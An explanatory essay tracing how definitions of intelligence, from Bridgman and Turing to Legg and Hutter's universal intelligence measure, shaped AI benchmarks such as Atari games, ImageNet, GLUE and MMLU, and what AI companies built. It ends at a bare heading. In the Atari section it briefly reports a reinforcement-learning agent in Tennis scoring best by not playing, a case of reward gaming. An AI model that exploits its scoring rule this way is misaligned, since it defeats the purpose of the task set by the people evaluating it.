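# How definitions of intelligence shape what AI companies build and measure

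## What an operational definition is and how it can steer research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that have intelligence, but psychologists and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of intelligence. Some people define it as the ability to reach goals. Others define it as spotting patterns, solving hard problems or learning new skills quickly. Some researchers would compare a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities, or ask whether it can do a paid job. A company that wants to know how intelligent its system is cannot test for all of this at once, so it has to choose some tasks and a scoring rule, which together make what researchers call a benchmark. That choice depends at least partly on what the company takes intelligence to be.

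How intelligence is defined matters more now that the largest AI companies have announced that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person, though the exact meaning is disputed. The term has steered trillions of dollars in investment while its meaning shifted, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). It is much less clear whether any particular definition changed what companies built or mostly described work already under way. The idea of tying a definition to a test is about a century old, and its best-known advocate was a physicist.

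### Defining a thing by measuring it

An operational definition defines a thing by how to test for it. Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who made the idea famous, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what a claim about such a pressure could mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Einstein's theory of relativity gave him another reason to define concepts by tests, since physicists had long spoken of distant events happening at the same moment without saying how anyone would check.

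In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. A ruler can measure a table but can't reach the moon, so astronomers calculate the moon's distance from the time light takes to travel it. Bridgman thought that these were strictly two concepts. Physicists may use one word for both only because the two methods give the same number wherever both can be used.

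Psychologists took up the doctrine more eagerly than physicists did, and the psychologist Edwin Boring had anticipated it in 1923, when he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* offered this as a narrow starting point, to hold until observation allowed psychologists to extend it. Boring began extending it immediately, noting that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which suggested a common factor behind the scores. He also saw what happens when readers forget how narrow the definition is. Army psychologists had put the average American adult's "mental age" at about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring answered that the figure described only tested intelligence; the army had competent surgeons who had scored low.

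Taken literally, an operational definition makes the test the meaning of the term, so nobody can ask whether the test is any good. For example, a researcher might define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate, which is easy to record. An animal that spent those hours running needs food more than one that slept, but both get the same score. Anyone who thinks the score leaves something out must already mean more by "hunger" than hours since eating.

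Psychologists call the missing property construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for cases where researchers have no single standard to check a test against and must combine several kinds of evidence. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. The researcher then finds that the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, that patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest, and that the scores have almost no relation to social class or career plans. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition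 does.

A test that has earned this kind of support can gain more authority than the judgement it was first checked against. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores agreed with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils, and would have discarded it otherwise. Cronbach and Meehl observed that by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, a psychologist would believe the score and look for what had misled the teachers. They thought this was legitimate because of the evidence behind the scale, but an AI benchmark can gain the same authority with far less evidence.

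### Turing's game and the child machine

The first famous operational test in AI is older than the field's name. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" He objected that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. His test starts as a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator questions both and tries to work out from their typed replies which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he has a man take the woman's part, so that the contest is between a machine and a person.

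Turing was more careful than most people who describe his imitation game. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well. On that reading, passing is considerable evidence that a machine thinks, but failing is little evidence that it doesn't.

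One of Turing's sample questions shows how the imitation game can reward something other than intelligence. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. A computer could give the right total at once, but its speed and accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. A machine built to win therefore has to be slow and sometimes wrong, so the game partly rewards resemblance to human weakness.

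The paper also proposes a way to build such a machine, though this part has received less attention. Turing guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely, which is the principle behind reinforcement learning. He doubted that this would be enough. A teacher who can only reward and punish can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the pupil would also need instructions in some language. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy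 "the teacher (or some other criterion)". The words in brackets mean that any scoring rule can replace the teacher, including the test itself.

The paper's argument moves from the test to the amount of work needed to program a machine to pass it, and then to machines that learn. Turing may not have had the ideas in that order. He had already described a restricted form of the test at the end of an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*.

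Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, traces his interest in AI to Turing's paper. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026 when OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra, he said that he read the paper when he was first learning to program and that Turing had "sidestepped the question" with an operational definition. He was struck by the child machine. A programmer normally has to understand a solution before writing it down, but the child machine offered a way to get solutions that no person had understood. At Harvard he asked his professors about doing AI research. They showed him language programs full of hard-coded rules, which he thought had nothing to do with what Turing had described, and he went to work at Stripe, a payments company. He returned to AI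 after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program that learned from examples, was followed by similar results and he found that some of his smartest college friends had moved into the field. He helped found OpenAI in 2015.

This is an executive's recollection, made many years later when he had a product to launch, and it is imprecise in places. He remembers a paper of some seventy pages, but it takes up 28 in the journal *Mind* (433 to 460). Even taken at face value, his account gives the test a small part. His ambition came from the learning proposal, and the results of 2012 and after seem to have determined when he acted on it.

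### A name without a test

Turing offered a test instead of arguing about the word, but the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came into use without a test. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a warning that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race, but hardly anyone noticed. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about AI at the human level and beyond. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky also joined the discussion, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese news site Huxiu about why people still don't call GPT-6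 AGI. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' term for the common factor in test scores. He also conceded that no real system is totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined; Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of it. This hardly mattered to a research community on the margins, which used the name to bring people together. People who later wanted to measure progress towards AGI had to supply their own tests, and these differed. Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure scores success at goals across many environments, while OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

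### Four routes from definition to practice

A definition of intelligence affects what a company does only if somebody uses it. The four main uses are choosing tests, training systems to do well on those tests, writing the definition into contracts or laws, and wording forecasts.

A definition steers research most directly through the choice of test. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compared the definitions that AI companies have published and argued that the framing shapes what observers measure and which problems a company can put off. OpenAI's wording draws attention to paid work, while Google DeepMind's draws it to "most cognitive tasks". They borrow Pei Wang's description of a definition as the "cornerstone of a research paradigm". Because they argue from wording, they can show where attention would go if engineers took the wording seriously, but not whether engineers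 do.

Once a score matters to a company, its engineers will train for it, and Goodhart's law then applies. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a child who knows the words on a vocabulary test probably reads a lot, so the score is a fair guide to how much the child reads. If a teacher drills the child on those words, the score rises even though the child reads no more than before. In Turing's game, the equivalent would be a machine that has learned to make arithmetic mistakes to pass as human. Fletcher and Khan apply the same idea to current models, whose strong benchmark results may reflect real progress or extensive optimisation around known tasks.

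Training towards a test can improve the quality the test is meant to measure. If the tasks are exactly what the company wants done, or so varied that only a broad ability would raise the score, the score and the quality can rise together for a long time. But a test's construct validity can change, and a benchmark that was a good guide for systems nobody had trained on it may be a poor one a year later.

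A definition in a contract can move money without changing how a system is trained or tested. For several years, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold changes both companies' incentives even while the technology stays the same, and may reward delay or vagueness about what a system can do. Huxiu reports that in April 2026 the companies replaced this condition with fixed dates.

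Turing made two forecasts in the same paragraph, and they show what a definition contributes to a forecast. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Anyone with a computer and some volunteers can check the first forecast. The second depends on how people talk, so checking it would require something close to the opinion poll he had ruled out. Two forecasters who agree completely about computers could still give dates decades apart if each is predicting a different one of these events. A government or an investor who plans around one of the dates is therefore planning for the particular event that forecaster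 was asked about.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Finding that a company's products match its definition of intelligence proves very little, since either could have come first. Stronger evidence of influence would show that the definition existed before the decision, that the people deciding cited it as a reason (ideally in documents from the time), and that they then redirected money, staff or training. Brockman's story is fairly good evidence that Turing's paper influenced him personally, because the paper came first, he cites it, and he changed careers. But he cites it in 2026 for a choice he made by 2015, and he cites its proposal for a learning machine rather than its test. His story is therefore weak evidence that Turing's test shaped anything OpenAI built.

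A company's choices may also have causes other than its definition of intelligence. It may train on text because it has a lot of text, build a larger model because it can now afford the computing power, or improve a system's programming ability because customers pay for programming. Each of these choices would produce a system that looks designed to fit some definition. One check is to compare companies that define intelligence differently. If they train their models on much the same tasks, their definitions probably aren't determining what they train on.

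The remaining possibility is that companies write their definitions afterwards, to fit what they have built. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Fletcher and Khan likewise see each company's definition becoming entangled with the features of its best model. Huxiu remarks that the people setting the standard are also the ones being tested against it, but allows that builders may be the best qualified to describe what they build. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not apply equally to every case. OpenAI published its charter more than four years before it released ChatGPT, so it is very unlikely to have tailored the wording to that product, though it may have had business plans in mind.

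Some claims that AGI has arrived come without a definition. Brockman said in September 2026 that "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Engineers cannot train a system towards a claim like that. But even a definition that someone wrote purely to flatter a product can have real effects if lawyers later put it into a contract or a rival builds a benchmark on it.

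## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", wrote the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. They had collected about seventy definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) chose ten with a similar outlook and looked for what they had in common. All ten concern an individual dealing with something outside itself. They mention success or profit, which implies a goal, and stress learning and adapting, which matter only if the individual can't know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

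This wording does not mention reasoning, memory or planning. Legg and Hutter regarded intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so an agent could be intelligent with different abilities, including some that people lack. They also left out efficiency. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

### The formula

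In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent acts repeatedly, and its environment responds each time with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that conveys the goal without language, as a treat does for a dog. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which wins half the time. A more intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

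They define an agent's intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which is a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
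- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over E, the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, a single number for the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They pointed out that IQ tests also reward this preference. A sensible person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

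The measure gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue would do very well in one fairly complex environment and fail in all others, so it ranks below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It ranks first by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. They therefore seem to have used the seventy definitions more to justify the formula than to produce it.

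Nobody can calculate Υ, because finding the shortest program for an environment would mean trying all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition rather than a test. They compared the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They thought it better to define the ideal and then look for good approximations. This is the opposite of Boring's approach, and it lets researchers ask whether any given test has construct validity.

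### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 everywhere.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight if A and C swap complexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03125 |
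| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The specialist scores 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244, so the specialist wins narrowly despite scoring zero in two of the three environments. After the swap, the specialist's score drops to about 0.031 and the generalist's stays at 0.244, although neither agent has changed. Deep Blue likewise scores low both because it is narrow and because chess is complex.

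Such a swap can happen because complexity depends on the programming language used, which theorists call the reference machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments with a list-like structure have short descriptions in Lisp, so they would count for more.

A standard mathematical result is that switching languages changes an object's complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates from one to the other. A thousand-bit translator hardly matters for an object whose shortest description is a million bits long. But the intelligence measure puts most of its weight on the very shortest programs, and each one-bit change in length halves or doubles a weight. In the example, a difference of three bits reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings could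 change in this way, though they expected little effect on highly capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

Hutter later showed, with Leike, how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015). In one environment they imagined, an agent gets the lowest reward forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and the highest reward forever if it is any other. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so that AIXI scores close to 0 and agents that start differently score close to 1. With another machine, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

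Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory test for whether a machine is natural, though they agreed that their rigged machines were not. This makes it hard to rule such machines out by objecting that nobody would choose one. Requiring that a short translator be enough to run an ordinary machine's programs doesn't help much, because one of the rigged machines needs only about ten extra bits to run them, even when the rigging is accurate to one part in a thousand. The length of a translator also depends on a choice of machine.

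Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, they would still have to justify giving simple environments the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and the formula also uses it to decide which tasks matter.

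### From random programs to Atari games

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later, he and Joel Veness of the University of Alberta turned the measure into a test that a computer could run. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic commands, treated each program as an environment and averaged an agent's rewards over thousands of them. Short programs came up more often than long ones, so simpler environments automatically counted for more. The agents ranked in a sensible order. One that acted at random scored zero, simple learners did better, and a practical approximation of AIXI scored highest if it had enough time to learn. Small changes to the language didn't alter the order, which is weak evidence that the choice of reference machine matters little, though Legg and Veness had tried only one basic design.

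A more practical drawback of the test was that hardly anyone would care how well an agent copes with a random program. Once the programs were about thirty symbols long, many of the environments looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, started from the same formula and proposed replacing "all computable environments" with games, which people already find interesting. They also wanted a time limit, since the original measure gives the same score to two agents that act identically, even if one takes much longer to choose each move.

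Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, made this kind of test practical. Their software let an agent play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, by reading the screen and moving a virtual joystick, with the change in score as its reward. They cited Hutter's and Legg's theories as attempts to formalise general competence, but thought formal measures needed much more work before they could match human-designed games. The games were varied, hard enough to interest human players, and not made to suit a particular algorithm.

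To discourage researchers from tailoring their methods to the test, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own on five games and then tested them on fifty others. One method did reasonably well on the first five and far worse on the rest. The theoretical problems also appeared in practice. In *Tennis*, the best policy was to avoid playing, because an agent that doesn't play can't lose a point. One method had a far better average score than the others entirely because of a single game, *Zaxxon*. This advantage disappeared with the median, so the ranking depended on how the games were weighted, as in the three-environment example.

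DeepMind's Atari agent made the platform famous. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes how a neural network took in the last four screens and estimated how many points each joystick action would eventually bring. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one. It stored its past experiences and learned from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Performance fell severely without it, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. The team used the same design and settings for 49 games but trained a separate network for each.

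The scores are on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. If random play earned 10 points and the tester 110, for example, an agent with 85 points would get 75%. The agent reached at least 75% on 29 of the 49 games. It reached about 2,500% on *Video Pinball*, with a raw score about two and a half times the tester's, because the tester had done little better than random play. It got 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull before earning any points. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from.

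The percentages also don't show how long the agent took to learn. It had about 38 days' worth of play on each game, while the tester had about two hours of practice. Legg and Hutter's formula counts rewards from the first move, so slow learning lowers the score. The Atari results measured skill only after training. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark also made of games, was meant to measure the learning as well.

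There is fairly good evidence that the definition influenced this work. It came first, the 2015 paper cites it when describing the goal of creating a single algorithm with a wide range of abilities, and Legg, Veness and Bellemare all co-wrote the paper. Veness, who had moved to DeepMind, used "aixi" as his work email name. But the work had other influences. AI researchers had used games since the 1950s, Naddaf was already writing Atari-playing programs at Alberta in 2010, and the neural network owed much to recent advances in image recognition. The definition best explains why DeepMind insisted that one unchanged algorithm should play dozens of games.

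*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that most publications in the field had come to use the Atari platform, and uses it too because results on anything else would be hard to compare. But Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that researchers were evaluating their agents on it in many different ways. The games were also so predictable that an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of moves, so Machado and colleagues added some randomness to the controls.

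### OpenAI's games

OpenAI's founders had a similar idea. Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015, before the company had really started, they imagined training an AI on screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse so it could do any task a person does on a computer. In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a common interface to many environments, including the Atari games, and then Universe, which let agents use more than a thousand games and websites through the screen. OpenAI described Universe as a way to measure and train general intelligence. In practice, this is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition, though OpenAI may not have taken the idea from them.

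Universe achieved little, and OpenAI soon dropped it. OpenAI's next big project, OpenAI Five, was much narrower. In April 2019, it beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a video game between teams of five. The system received numbers describing the state of the game rather than the pixels on the screen, and it could handle only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters. By Legg and Hutter's measure, it was a specialized system like Deep Blue. Its training algorithm was more general, and OpenAI also used it to teach a robot hand to turn a block.

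### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In *Reward is enough* (2021), DeepMind researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, language, social skills and the other abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them. Legg and Hutter had made breadth part of the definition by adding up rewards over many environments, whereas Silver and his colleagues expected breadth to emerge from one environment, provided it was as complicated as the natural world.

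Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number represents conflicting goals poorly, such as finding food and avoiding predators. They preferred agents that track several rewards separately. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh themselves, proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation. One example is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. This is a bigger problem for common practice than for Legg and Hutter's definition, in which rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far.

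The most serious practical objection is that a reward may be enough in principle but take far too long to work. Silver and his colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. *Montezuma's Revenge* had already shown that an agent can play for weeks without learning anything if it never happens to find a reward. Several well-known arguments about AI risk also rest on the idea that intelligence is success at pursuing any goal.

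### What language models changed

OpenAI found another route to broad abilities. It trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. GPT-3 could then translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these tasks. One can describe prediction as an environment that rewards each correct guess, so Legg and Hutter's definition still covers it. But the definition gave no reason to expect that a model would learn so much more from predicting text than from playing hundreds of video games.

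Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who worked on Universe, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the project had come far too early. He said that agents pressing keys and clicking at random earned too few rewards to learn from, and that they first needed the knowledge a language model learns from text.

Companies returned to reinforcement learning once models had that knowledge. For ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as rewards. From 2024, companies also rewarded models for correctly solving problems whose answers a computer could check, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear example in January 2025. It took a model that had already learned from about 15 trillion pieces of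 text and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without giving it examples of worked solutions. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Companies now train agents in much the same way, for example by letting a model edit software and rewarding it if the program then passes its tests.

Silver and Sutton took this as the start of a larger shift. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that the best systems would soon have little more to learn from human-written text and would learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. The results so far support a weaker claim than the one from 2021. Rewards have worked very well on models that had already learned a great deal, while agents that started from nothing made little progress in Universe. The return of rewards also owes little to any definition of intelligence.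 Most likely because it works, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reward their models for correct answers, even though they define AGI differently.

Brockman sees GPT-6 Astra's ability to operate a computer as the fulfilment of the 2015 plan. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software. The ambition seems to have lasted, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to pursue it. Brockman explained that much software has no special interface for AI, so a model that can use a screen can work with programs that AI previously couldn't use.

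The success of language models has also led some writers to seek a different definition. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objected that a program that generates images has no obvious environment, goal or reward. He defined intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce new ones. By this definition, a model is intelligent with respect to the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli if judges can't tell its drawings from the company's real frames. Legg and Hutter's idea becomes a special case in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward". Ng's definition handles image generators better, but somebody still has to choose the concepts and the judges, which is a problem similar to deciding how to weight environments.

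In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compared six definitions, including reward maximisation, and preferred one based on prediction. He found that prediction alone couldn't explain how an accurate forecast leads to useful behaviour, so he added the ability to benefit from one's predictions to the definition. That addition brings back much of what Legg and Hutter meant by a goal, since a forecast can only benefit an agent for which some outcomes are better than others.

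## Intelligence as recognising patterns in data

Most machine-learning researchers have not used the notion of benefit that Chen added to prediction. They give a system some examples, have it predict or classify new ones, and count its mistakes. The underlying view is that a system is intelligent to the degree that it gets unseen examples right, as long as they come from the same source as the examples it learned from. Few people have defended this as a full definition of intelligence. It gained influence through the testing method, which spread so widely that for years researchers more or less equated progress with a lower error rate.

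### Training sets and test sets

A system has to be tested on unseen examples because computers can memorise the ones they are given. A program that stores a million photographs with their labels makes no mistakes on those photographs, but it cannot label a new one. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set, which the system learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. The error rate is the share of test examples the system gets wrong.

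Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions under which this figure is a good estimate of how the system would do on an endless supply of similar examples. The system must not have learned from the test set, the test examples must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. The third condition is usually the easiest to meet. If a system gets 16.4% of 100,000 test images wrong, chance would typically move the result by only about 0.12 percentage points. Even when all three conditions are met, a researcher can't tell from the figure how the system would do on examples from a different source.

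Bill Highleyman described many of these principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition, and sent his dataset to other researchers. The method became routine only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it in the 1980s, having funded decades of AI research that fell far short of its promises. In what researchers now call the common task framework, every team gets the same training data, attempts the same task and submits its system to a referee. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that speech researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour. The framework guarded against grand claims about intelligence, and its first tasks were narrow and practical, such as transcribing speech.

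### ImageNet

The most influential test of this kind came from Fei-Fei Li, who in 2006 began planning a collection of images for every noun in English. Her team took the nouns from WordNet, a database of words, gathered photographs from the internet and paid online workers to check them. By August 2014, the collection, called ImageNet, had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and a system could make five guesses about each image.

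The winning error rate in the classification contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, cut it to 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The best rival team had 26.2%. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which detects the same small patterns all over an image and combines them into larger ones. By 2014, all the leading teams relied on such networks. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

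People often compare these figures with a human error rate of about 5%, which comes mainly from one person, Andrej Karpathy. Then a student in Li's group, he practised on several hundred images and labelled 1,500 more. Much of the difficulty was in telling apart the many breeds of dog, which most people can't do.

AlexNet's result changed what researchers worked on and whom companies hired. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Hinton and his two students had set up the year before. According to a blog post by the manufacturer 3M, the price was $44 million and the rival bidders were Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton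 by offering to let him run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. The hardware industry followed more slowly. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet in his bedroom on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games. In 2014 Nvidia released a software library for neural networks, and in 2017 it began selling a chip with circuits made specially for them.

It is hard to say how much of this the test itself caused. Neural networks needed a great deal of data and cheap computing power, and both had only recently become available. Sutskever already believed that networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet gave him a chance to test this. The best evidence that the contest mattered is that in 2011, the year before, another convolutional network trained on graphics cards, DanNet, won four image-recognition contests and hardly anyone in computer vision changed course. Hsu attributes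 this to DanNet's smaller datasets. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thought that researchers' prejudice against neural networks might have lasted many more years without a striking result on a test they all understood. *Academic competitions* (2023) gives the contest a smaller role, as a catalyst and testing ground for methods it did not produce. These accounts are fairly consistent if the contest did little to inspire the invention but helped greatly to persuade other researchers to adopt it.

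*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the researchers Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks are partly to blame for how quickly approaches other than neural networks faded after about 2014. Neural networks improve reliably with more data and computing power, so they do well on benchmarks that measure only accuracy. A method would not have scored higher on these benchmarks for being easier to understand or needing fewer examples.

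### From GLUE to MMLU

Researchers working on language soon wanted a benchmark like ImageNet. A group led by Alex Wang and Samuel Bowman at New York University released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) in April 2018. It combined nine tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. That October, Google's BERT, which had learned by filling in missing words in a large amount of text, raised the best score by 7.7 points to 80.5. Models passed the human score on GLUE about eight months later. Wang and his colleagues had already released SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks, and models passed the human score on it in January 2021.

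Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020, with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and moral philosophy. Guessing scores 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. By late 2024 the best models all scored around 90%, which left little room for improvement. Researchers who checked a sample of the questions estimated that about 6.5% contained errors.

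| Test | Released | Human score | Models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 |

MMLU also broke with the original method. For most GLUE tasks, a model was first trained on thousands of examples from the same source as the test. MMLU supplies only five practice questions per subject, so the model must have learned the rest from the text it was trained on, which in effect had become much of the internet. This made the test far more interesting, but nobody could be sure any longer that the model hadn't seen the questions.

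### Prediction as intelligence itself

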